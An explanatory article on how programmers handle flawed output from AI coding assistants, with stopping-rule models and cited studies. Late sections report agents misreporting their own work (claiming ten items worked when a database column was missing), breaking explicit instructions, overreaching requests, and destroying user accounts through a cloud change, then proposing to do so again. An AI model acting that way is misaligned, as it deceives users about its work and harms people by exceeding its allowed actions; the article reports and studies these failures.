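# When AI Coding Assistants Fall Short: How Programmers Give Up, Settle or Adjust

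## What AI coding assistants produce and what programmers can do with it

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, to write, change or explain computer code. Programmers describe what they want, or begin typing, and the assistant produces code that they can keep, change or throw away. The first of these tools became widely available in 2021 and 2022, and by 2026 many programmers let them type nearly all of their code. The output is often useful but not quite right. It may be wrong, incomplete, insecure, hard to maintain or not what the programmer had in mind. Any of these problems makes the result suboptimal, and the programmer then has to ask again, fix the code by hand, accept it as it is or give up on the assistant.

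### From request to commit

A small programming job might be to add a filter to the internal page where a web shop lists its orders, so that staff can see only the orders placed between two dates. The shop's code is in a repository, which stores the files and their history.

Completion, the oldest kind of assistant, works inside the text editor. When the programmer types the name of a new function, a few lines of suggested code appear after the cursor. The programmer can press one key to accept them or keep typing to dismiss them. Editors had offered rule-based completion since the 1990s, but it could do little more than suggest names already in the project. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the field (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), dates the change to OpenAI's Codex model of 2021. In a test using written descriptions of 164 short Python functions, Codex wrote a correct function on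 the first attempt for 28.8% of them. GitHub built its completion tool, Copilot, on Codex.

A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language ("add a date filter to the orders page") and returns code, usually with an explanation. In the simplest setup, the programmer copies the code into the right file. From 2023, editors such as Cursor put the conversation next to the code and let the assistant read the project and propose changes for the programmer to review. A turn is one message and the assistant's response, and a session is the whole series of turns.

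A coding agent works through many steps by itself. Given the same request, it searches the repository for the orders page, edits that file and perhaps the server code behind it, runs the project's tests, reads the errors and edits again. It stops when it finishes or needs a person to resolve a problem. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool spread in 2024 and 2025. Browser-based builders such as Lovable and Replit work in a similar way, generating whole applications from descriptions for people who cannot program.

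The code then goes through much the same steps, whichever assistant wrote the filter. The programmer or the agent runs the tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check the result against the expected one. A commit saves the changed lines as one labelled step in the repository's history. On a shared project, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the common code. In code review, another programmer reads the change before it is merged. In open-source projects, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to merge it.

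A completion is a few lines long, and the programmer sees it at once. An agent may have changed a dozen files before anyone looks, so the programmer has more to read, and more to undo if the result is bad.

### How a result falls short

Visible failures are the easiest faults to deal with. The page does not load, a test fails, or the program stops with an error message that gives a file and line number. The programmer knows straight away that something is wrong and has a place to start.

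Now suppose that the page loads, the filter appears, and choosing 1 to 31 March brings up a plausible list. The code compares each order with midnight at the start of 31 March, so nearly every order from the last day is missing, but no error message appears. To find the mistake, the programmer has to know what the correct list would be, think to check the last day, and trace a missing order back to the faulty comparison. If nobody does this before the merge, the error may surface weeks later as a wrong monthly total, when other code already relies on the filter and nobody remembers how it works. An error that produces a wrong answer is therefore harder to find than one that crashes the program, because the programmer has to suspect it before looking for it.

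Tests help only if they check for the right behaviour. An agent that has misread the request can write a test that repeats the misreading, and the test will pass. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, check for a related weakness by running the agent's new tests on the code from before the repair. The tests should fail there, and any that pass have not captured the problem.

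Checking the code carefully once is not enough. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, a language model's output varies from run to run, and a request for an improvement can easily introduce errors in unrelated parts of the program. For example, a filter that worked correctly may stop working after a request to change the colour of a button.

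Other results are correct but incomplete. The new filter works on the screen, but the button that exports orders to a spreadsheet still exports all of them. In a typical case from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the request describes a bug in one part of the code, but the same bug is also in a parallel part that the request does not mention. An agent that fixes only the first has followed the request literally but left the software broken.

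Finally, code can do everything the request called for and still be insecure or hard to maintain. The filter might copy the dates from the web address straight into a database command, which would let an outsider insert their own commands. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) describes a security flaw that exposed user data in more than 170 applications generated on the Lovable platform.

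Poor maintainability is a less dramatic problem. Programmers use the term "code smells" for patterns that may not cause a failure now but make later changes slower or riskier. Da Mota examined nine generated applications, and almost everything an automated checker flagged in them was a code smell. Lu and colleagues describe a task from a real project, which was to send every warning message through one new function. For messages of several lines, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The project's maintainer would merge only code that used the function properly, so the model's version failed.

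Many of these faults arise because the request leaves something out. A programmer who types "Add a date filter" hasn't mentioned the export button, the last day of the month or the project's existing date-handling code. An experienced colleague would fill in most of that. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found while building and deploying it that models have trouble inferring what the user intends, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term consequences of a change. People have to step in when models get these things wrong.

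### Four responses

When the filter drops the last day of March, the programmer can ask again, for example by pasting in an error message, pointing out the missing orders or rewriting the whole request with more detail. With an agent, the programmer can also interrupt the work and redirect it.

The programmer can also take over and finish, repair or revert the work by hand. Here the repair is a single comparison, and someone who can read the code may fix it faster than they could describe it. After a takeover this small, the programmer can go back to the assistant for the next job. A takeover can also mean deleting everything the agent wrote and starting again. Many users of browser-based builders cannot take over because they cannot program.

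The programmer can also accept the result. Sometimes this is a deliberate choice, because only three people use the page and the filter is good enough for it. The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing". Often, though, programmers accept the faulty filter without deciding to, because they never noticed the missing orders.

The remaining response is abandonment, in which the programmer stops pursuing a result through the assistant. The word covers decisions of very different weight:

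- Abandoning an answer means discarding one piece of output. The programmer rejects the filter code and perhaps starts a new session with a different approach.
- Abandoning a task means that the assistant no longer has a part in this job. The programmer writes the filter alone, or the shop does without one.
- Abandoning the tool means no longer using the assistant, whatever the job.

Takeover and abandonment overlap. A programmer who discards the agent's work and writes the code by hand has done both, while one who corrects a single line has only taken over. This distinction matters when reading statistics on the subject, because programmers can discard many of a tool's answers and still use it heavily and be satisfied with it.

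### How reliable the tools are in late 2026

How often programmers face this choice depends on how often the first result is good enough. By late 2026, agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long an expert needs for each of its tasks, then fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length.

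At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set had few very long tasks. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It adds that the models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

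Even on checkable work, a 50% horizon of a week would mean that about half of the attempts at week-long tasks fail. Code that passes the checks also may not be code that a colleague would want to keep. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The changes came from an earlier generation of agents, from mid-2024 to late 2025. The result covers only first attempts, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

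FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, judges code by the standards of the people who maintain the repository. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are short and leave much unstated, as real ones do. By contrast, one task in the rival benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 specifies that the agent's code must match a particular version of a library and run 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode's maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some are "blocking", meaning that a reviewer would reject the change for failing that criterion alone. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other solution earns a weighted share of the points, including points for style and readability.

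The best score at launch was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the figures from Anthropic's own comparison two weeks later:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 41.1% |

The score of 49.1% probably understates somewhat the share of changes that meet the merge standard by clearing every blocking criterion. That share can't be lower than 49.1%, because no solution can earn more than full marks. The tasks are also much harder than adding a date filter, so the score is a poor guide to how often an agent gets a small job right. Still, on demanding work in large codebases, the best public model's first attempt may fall short of the merge standard nearly half the time.

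More computing does not reliably improve results. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at its maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the setting just below.

A model can do impressive work on some tasks and still fall short on others. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In the same season, the research institute Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

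### Vibe coding

Programmers can also skip most of the checking. On 2 February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent computer scientist, posted on X about what he called "vibe coding", in which the programmer talks to the assistant and can "forget that the code even exists". The *Vibe Coding* entry on Fowler's site reproduces the post. Karpathy accepted every change without reading it. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or would "ask for random changes until it goes away". He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

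So failure was part of vibe coding from the beginning. In the post, the programmer asks the assistant repeatedly, accepts code without reading it and, in one case, gives up on a repair and works around the problem. The programmer never takes over and fixes the code by hand, which would require reading it.

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, wrote the following month that it is not vibe coding if the programmer has reviewed, tested and understood everything the model wrote. Michels and colleagues adopt this distinction. Many people now use the term more loosely, for any work in which the AI writes virtually all the code. The entry on Fowler's site proposes the term "agentic programming" for when programmers let agents write the code but still review it and care about its structure.

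Some time after the post, Gizmodo quoted Karpathy as saying that he had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". But in June 2026, in a post about Claude Fable 5 that Willison reproduced, he wrote that working software increasingly "comes out on a tap".

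## The choice between another prompt, manual work and acceptance

A programmer who can read code is free to leave Karpathy's loop of pasted error messages at any point, by writing the fix or accepting the fault. Whether leaving is worthwhile depends on how long each option takes and how likely the next prompt is to work. A small mathematical model makes the comparison explicit. Its values for minutes spent, the chance of a flaw and the chance of finding one are illustrative, not measured.

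### When another prompt pays

Suppose one more prompt costs c minutes, which covers writing it, waiting for the assistant and checking the result. Doing the task by hand takes m minutes, and the next prompt succeeds with probability p. Going straight to manual work costs m. Trying one prompt first costs c for certain and then m only if the prompt fails, or c + (1 − p) × m on average. The prompt is therefore worth it while

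p × m > c.

If c is 5 minutes and the manual job takes 60, another prompt is worth trying when its chance of success is above 1 in 12. For a 20-minute job, the chance has to be above 1 in 4. Someone who has already found the faulty comparison in the date filter might correct it in 2 minutes, so a 5-minute prompt would waste time even if it were certain to work.

The programmer doesn't know the success rate p, but every failure is evidence about it. Suppose all values of p between 0 and 1 seem equally likely at first (a uniform prior). The chance of n failures in a row is then 1/(n+1), and the chance of n failures followed by a success is 1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(n+2), the chance that the next prompt works after n have failed.

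| Failed prompts so far | Chance that the next one works | Expected saving, 60-minute task | Expected saving, 20-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 30 min | 10 min |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20 min | 6.7 min |
| 2 | 1/4 | 15 min | 5 min |
| 5 | 1/7 | 8.6 min | 2.9 min |
| 10 | 1/12 | 5 min | 1.7 min |

If each prompt takes 5 minutes (c = 5), break-even comes after ten failures on the 60-minute task and after two on the 20-minute task. Following the rule on the shorter task takes about 14 minutes on average, compared with 20 by hand. One time in three, though, both prompts fail and the task takes 30 minutes.

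The 10 minutes lost on those two prompts don't affect which option is better, because they are part of the total either way. Manual work would bring the total to 30 minutes. A third prompt, followed by manual work if it fails, would also bring it to 30 minutes on average. The failures matter only as evidence about p. People often stop later than this, and *CentaurEval* (2025) describes some who let an AI pursue a wrong approach for over 40 minutes before they reviewed it.

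The rule looks only one prompt ahead, which is enough if failures can only lower p. In that case, a run of four prompts can't be worth it when a single one is not. In any plan that continues past break-even, the last prompt is on average not worth sending, so the plan improves without it. The same then applies to the prompt before it, and so on back to the present. A textbook chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, proves the general result for problems with a fixed final step. It traces the idea to Chow and Robbins (1961), who called a problem "monotone" if, once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it also favours stopping at every later step.

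### Where the minutes go

Typing the prompt may be a small part of c. The most detailed measurements come from code completion. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers short coding tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of their session and labelled each part with one of 12 states, such as "writing new functionality", "prompt crafting" or "waiting for suggestion".

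Verifying suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session, ahead of writing new code at about 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. All the activities that exist only because of Copilot, including waiting and writing prompts, took 51.5%.

Programmers often accepted a suggestion before checking it and planned to examine it afterwards, sometimes because Copilot was offering the code line by line and one line made no sense without the next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. For the suggestions accepted before checking, counting the later checks raised the average verification time from about 3 seconds to 15, so a measurement that stops at acceptance misses most of that time.

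The study also recorded 59 spells of prompt writing, 81.3% of which ended in an accepted suggestion. One participant asked for the position of the largest value in a table of correlations, got code that returned the value itself, reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion. The 81.3% does not estimate p, because a spell could contain several prompts and the programmer might still have to repair the accepted code. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that some people fall into "prompt crafting rabbit holes" when writing the function themselves would be quicker. They could not test this, since nobody did the tasks without Copilot. They measured much of c in the cost model, but not m. They also left out long-term harm, such as from accepting code with a security flaw.

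The same team put the comparison into a formula the following year. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, asked when Copilot should display a suggestion at all. Their answer is to hide it if the chance that the programmer accepts it is below

(verification time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

This refines the p > c/m rule to reflect that accepted code may still need editing, so it saves less than the full time of writing it by hand. If the assistant's version of a 20-minute job needs 8 minutes of repair, success saves 12 minutes, and a 5-minute prompt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 42%, instead of 25%. Waiting time counts only if the programmer isn't doing something else. The full formula proved difficult to apply. The team had records from 535 programmers, but their best predictor of verification time explained only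 13% of its variation, so they predicted only acceptance.

Comparing the options by time alone also leaves out mental effort. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most reported that agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample was not representative. For developers who find supervision demanding, a prompt that takes 5 minutes may be more tiring than 5 minutes of easier work.

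### How quickly the chance of success falls

The uniform prior is a convenient assumption, and at least one set of records suggests that it is far too hopeful about retries. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, used repeated runs of one agent, OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks, and allowing two, three or four attempts raised this to 66.1%, 68.5% and 70.0%. Dividing each gain by the share of tasks still unsolved gives the chance that the next attempt works:

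| Failed attempts so far | Uniform prior | Huang's records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% |

With these rates and the same illustrative minutes, the 60-minute task justifies two prompts instead of ten, and the 20-minute task only one.

The chance of success falls between attempts because the remaining tasks are harder on average, not because the agent gets worse. In Huang's example, half the tasks in a batch have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, so the average chance on the first attempt is 50%. Most of the easy tasks succeed and drop out, which leaves hard tasks as 90% of the failures and lowers the average chance on the next attempt to 18%. In general, a failure lowers the average chance by the variance in p among the remaining tasks divided by the current chance of failure, so the drop is larger when the tasks differ more.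 The uniform prior has a variance of 1/12, so the first failure lowers the chance by 1/12 ÷ 1/2, or 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3, as in the table.

The average cost per completed task can obscure how expensive later attempts are. The agent's computing cost averaged $0.70 per completed task with one attempt and $1.32 with up to four, but each extra completion from the fourth attempt cost about $10.14.

Huang's retries, however, gave the agent no information about what had gone wrong. Each one restored the original files and repeated the original prompt. A programmer's next prompt usually includes something new. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) followed developers using an agent on software issues. They asked for no refinements in only 19% of the issues they solved. Those who supplied expert knowledge tended to do better than those who supplied only background and left the whole task to the agent.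 The developers chose what to supply, so some of that difference may be due to skill. Still, p may be higher for a prompt that adds the missing fact than for the prompts that failed.

A longer conversation can also lower p. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 language models in simulated conversations and found that performance was on average 39% lower when a request was spread over several turns than when it was given in full in one. Models that made an early mistake tended not to recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) attributes the loss to misread intentions, and reduced it by having a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

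*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) tested clearing the conversation altogether. When 18 language models repaired their own failed solutions to short Python problems, most lost 60–80% of their repair ability within two or three attempts. Starting again from the original problem statement, within the same total of six attempts, raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3% of problems solved. Models that already solved over 90% gained about three points at most. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved every problem within two attempts, so its decay could not be measured. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current agents on large codebases. The more durable point is that p depends on the task, the conversation and the tool together, so changing one of them partly resets the count of failures.

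Switching to another model helps only partly, because AI models tend to fail in the same places. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of coding requests. When two models both failed on a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. A programmer who switches models after three failures should expect better odds than on a fourth identical try, but worse odds than on a fresh task.

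### What a failed prompt teaches

The calculation so far assumes that a failed prompt leaves the programmer where they started. In practice, a failure may show which file holds the bug or rule out a cause, which shortens the manual work. If each failure takes k minutes off m, another prompt is worth it while p × m + (1 − p) × k exceeds c. On the 20-minute task, the third prompt only broke even, with an expected value of 5 minutes. If its failure would save 2 minutes of manual work, its expected value rises to 6.5 minutes and it becomes worth trying. But k can also be negative, because a failed prompt can add manual work, as when an agent makes bad edits across a dozen files.

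Learning can also make it a mistake to look only one step ahead. Suppose that on the 60-minute task another attempt at a fix has a 5% chance of working. It would take 5 minutes and save 3 on average, so under the rule the programmer stops. But the programmer could instead spend 5 minutes having the agent log what the program does with each date. The log wouldn't fix anything itself, but it might raise the next prompt's chance of success to 50%. Together the two prompts would then take 10 minutes and save 30 on average. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a numerical example: if stopping now yields 1, stopping after one step yields 0 and stopping after two yields 2, then someone who looks one step ahead stops at once and misses the 2. The one-step rule is safe for repeats of the same request, but it undervalues a prompt meant to diagnose the problem.

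A simulation points to the same danger of stopping too early on hard work. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play employees supervising a coding agent. Some were told to keep the agent working, and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. The cost-conscious supervisors used less than half as many tokens, the units of text in which providers meter use, and had almost the same overall success rate (48.2%, against 48.8% for the others). On the hard tasks, however, they succeeded 25.0% of the time, against 39.8% for the others. Human supervisors may behave differently, but the result fits the rule in one respect, because hard tasks usually have a large m, which justifies more attempts.

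### When a check pays

Accepting a flaw can also take up time later. If the programmer knows about the flaw and living with it would take less time than m, that lower figure replaces m in the stopping rule. Suppose the export button that ignores the date filter will cause 8 minutes of annoyance over the life of the page. Twenty minutes of manual repair is then not worth it, and a 5-minute prompt is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 63%.

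More often the programmer knows of no flaw and has to decide whether to look for one. Let r be the chance that a flaw remains, d the chance that the check finds it, and L the later cost of missing it, over and above what the repair would cost today. A check that takes v minutes is worth it if

d × r × L > v.

With r at 0.2, d at 0.7 and L at 120 minutes, the check saves 16.8 minutes on average, so it is worth 10 minutes of the programmer's time. A test that repeats the agent's misreading has a d close to zero, so it saves almost no time, however quickly it runs.

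Checking has diminishing returns, much as prompting does. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a remaining flaw falls from 20% to about 7%. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would then save just under 6 minutes on average, so it would not be worth spending 10 minutes on.

Much also depends on who bears the loss from a flaw. If half of L falls on colleagues or customers, the programmer's own expected saving drops to 8.4 minutes and the 10-minute check is no longer worth the programmer's time, although it still saves everyone together an expected 16.8 minutes. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that employees who care only about their own interests will choose the level of checking that is best for everyone if the penalty they expect for a defect equals the damage it does to others. In the example, that expected penalty is worth 60 minutes. If the firm traces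 only one flaw in four to its author, the penalty for each traced flaw would have to be worth 240 minutes.

People seem to weigh such trade-offs, even if they don't do the multiplication. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) borrows a framework from behavioural economics in which people compare, often subconsciously, the effort of verifying an AI's answer with the benefit. On this view, someone may skip a check because of the effort it takes, and not simply out of carelessness.

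### Probabilities that nobody knows

Both rules depend on probabilities that the programmer has to guess, and asking the agent is little help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, and had the same models estimate the chance that the finished work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's was 77%, compared with an actual 22%. On a 20-minute job with 5-minute prompts, where the threshold is 25%, a programmer who believed Gemini's estimate would delegate the job even though the actual success rate was too low to justify it.

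Estimates made during the run were no better guide, because they usually fell by about the same amount whether the attempt was heading for success or failure. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, cut the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but roughly doubled the cost.

A better starting value for p is the agent's record on similar work. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends using results from tasks of comparable difficulty, since a single benchmark average hides the conditions under which an agent fails. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) predicts an agent's chance of success on a task it has not tried from features such as the problem statement and the state of the repository. Some of its predictions also use the reference solution, which a programmer deciding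 whether to delegate does not have.

People also misjudge r and d. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that developers can struggle to tell correct from incorrect AI output while remaining confident in their judgment. In the checking example, a programmer who thinks the chance of a flaw is 10% when it is 20% values the check at 8.4 minutes and skips it, as they would if someone else bore half the damage.

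### When "good enough" is rational

Herbert Simon built his account of choice on this kind of ignorance. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that there was no evidence that people make the calculations of classical economic theory when a choice is at all complex. His example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An owner who knew the odds of every future offer could calculate the best minimum price for each day, which equals what they could expect to get by waiting. An owner without that knowledge starts with a high minimum, adjusts it as offers come in, and accepts the first offer that meets it. Simon later called this satisficing.

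Simon called the bar an "aspiration level" and thought that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He also saw that, if people could measure the costs and payoffs of searching, one could speak of an "optimal degree of persistence", which is what the stopping rule calculates. But he objected that people generally don't know these costs. A programmer who decides on "three tries, then I write it myself" is satisficing about the search as well as the code. That may be as sensible as any calculation, given how little anyone knows about p.

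After four failed prompts, a programmer may lose patience and accept a date filter that they would have rejected after the first. The filter still leaves out orders from the last day of March, which will cost the shop as much as it would have an hour earlier. Programmers can reasonably lower their standards when the failures show that a better result would take more work than it is worth, but not when they are only tired.

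*Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) gives the usual justification for stopping at good enough: looking further can take more effort than the whole decision is worth. This is clearly true of choosing a restaurant but unconvincing when lives are at stake. The stakes in code vary just as widely. In a throwaway prototype that one person will use for an afternoon, a missed flaw might waste 10 minutes. With r and d as before, the check saves 1.4 minutes on average and takes 10, so accepting the code unread is the rational choice. If the shop then decides to keep the prototype and run real orders through it, L goes back up to 120 minutes or more, and the check becomes worth doing.

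## Asking again: how programmers correct a failed result

To repair a bad result by asking again, the programmer must notice the fault and describe it, the assistant must produce a new attempt that removes it, and the programmer must check that attempt. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, asking again once would repair about 66% of faults. The stopping rule's p, the chance that the next prompt works, doesn't include the chance of noticing the fault, because programmers don't send prompts about faults they haven't seen.

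### The repair loop

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents can usually fix a defect once someone describes it, but rarely avoid it unprompted. They collected 212 pairs of changes from open-source projects, in which the second change repaired a defect introduced by the first. They then gave eleven models the first task without mentioning the defect. On average, the models completed the task 60.7% of the time, but did so while avoiding the defect only 14.8% of the time. When the researchers told the models what the defect was, the average success rate was 91.2%.

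The original changes had also passed human review, and the repair came a median of 88 days later. In one case, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises virtual environments, which are self-contained Python installations. The new code looked for a file that environments made with the package manager conda lacked, and users reported the breakage 23 days after the merge. In 129 of the 212 pairs, the defect produced a wrong result without an error message, as with the orders missing from 31 March. Patel and colleagues chose tasks on which a human developer had already introduced a defect, so the 14.8% does not estimate how often agents write sound code in ordinary work.

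A false report of success makes a failure harder to notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, describe a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete and working. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column that the code needed.

A useful description of a fault gives the agent a case it can reproduce, such as "choosing 1 to 31 March leaves out the orders from the 31st", whereas "the filter is broken" leaves it to guess. Vague wording can lead the agent to make the wrong change. One developer in Tang and colleagues' records asked whether a page could have pagination, got endless scrolling, and had to ask how to reach the next page. Another asked why a slide was in landscape format. This developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape,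 but the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides.

Developers give much of their instruction after the agent has produced something. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they worked. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's model for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, in which the operator plans, teaches the machine and then monitors it. With coding agents, developers generally did the teaching after they had reviewed the output, alongside fixing the code by hand.

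Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) looked at which kinds of user message came before a successful repair in *Developer-LLM Conversations*. Their dataset, CodeChat, contains 587,568 coding conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to July 2025. They sampled 383 places where one response had a syntax error, which prevents the computer from parsing the code, and the next response had none. In 23.0% of them, the user had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. Questions that steered the model towards the answer made up 17.0%, and specific instructions 16.4%. The sample left out follow-ups that failed, so these percentages are not success rates. The most common kind of message would probably rank first even if it worked no better than the others.

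A new attempt can repeat the mistake or cause new damage. In the worst case Tang and colleagues report, a developer wanted to add passwordless login, and the agent made a cloud configuration change that destroyed existing user accounts. After the developer objected, the agent's next change would have deleted the accounts again.

Programmers can easily check a corrected result too narrowly. Suppose an agent repairs a date filter for March orders by moving the cut-off from midnight at the start of 31 March to midnight at the start of 1 April, but keeps the comparison "up to and including". The missing orders come back, but a programmer who checks only for them won't notice that an order placed at exactly midnight on 1 April now counts as a March order.

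### How often programmers push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this loop begins. Its data come from Entire.io, a tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the resulting commits. Developers choose to install it and to publish the logs with their public code. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of sessions used Claude Code. The dataset represents early adopters who work publicly, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. It also omits sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because those logs never reach a commit.

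The team used language models to label the messages. A message counts as pushback if it corrects the agent ("you changed the wrong file"), rejects its work ("undo that") or reports a failure ("it's still crashing"). In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns. They did one or the other in 50.2% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

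The pushback rate was about the same in vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. Pasting in error messages, as Karpathy does when vibe coding, would count as a failure report.

The 46% pushback rate includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so it is not the share of turns the agent got wrong. Many of the corrections also came in sessions that went well, since a language model scored 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

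The labels add further uncertainty. Two people who labelled the same 90 messages agreed on whether a message was pushback 94% of the time, but the model that labelled the full dataset was right on only 79% of a test set of 100. If the model mislabels pushback and other messages equally often, a measured pushback rate of 46% corresponds to a true rate of about 43%. The true rate could be as low as 25% if every mistake was a false report of pushback, or as high as 67% if every mistake was a failure to detect it.

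Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. At that point, the user has just read the plan and can redirect the agent before it changes any code. Other users interrupt because the agent has misunderstood. One user asked for an update to a project's README file, which describes the project to newcomers, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

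Waiting is usually a small part of the burden of a retry. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, so most of c in the stopping rule probably comes from reading, describing and checking. How often users push back also varies with the kind of work. They did so on 74% of prompts about the visible front end of an application, one of the two highest rates among 20 topics. Faults on a screen are easy to see, and people often have firm opinions about how a page should look, so the high rate may reflect how readily users notice faults as much as the quality of the code.

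Many papers cite the smaller April 2026 release of SWE-chat, in which the pushback rate was 41% and the interruption rate was 5%. The pushback rate is higher in the September release, but this is not good evidence that agents got worse, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and the rates within the September data stayed fairly stable from January onwards.

### What went wrong and what it cost

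Tang and colleagues asked what the developers were objecting to. They combined 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, with 5,785 from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some data. A language model searched these 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

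The episodes took seven main forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have more than one:

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
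| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

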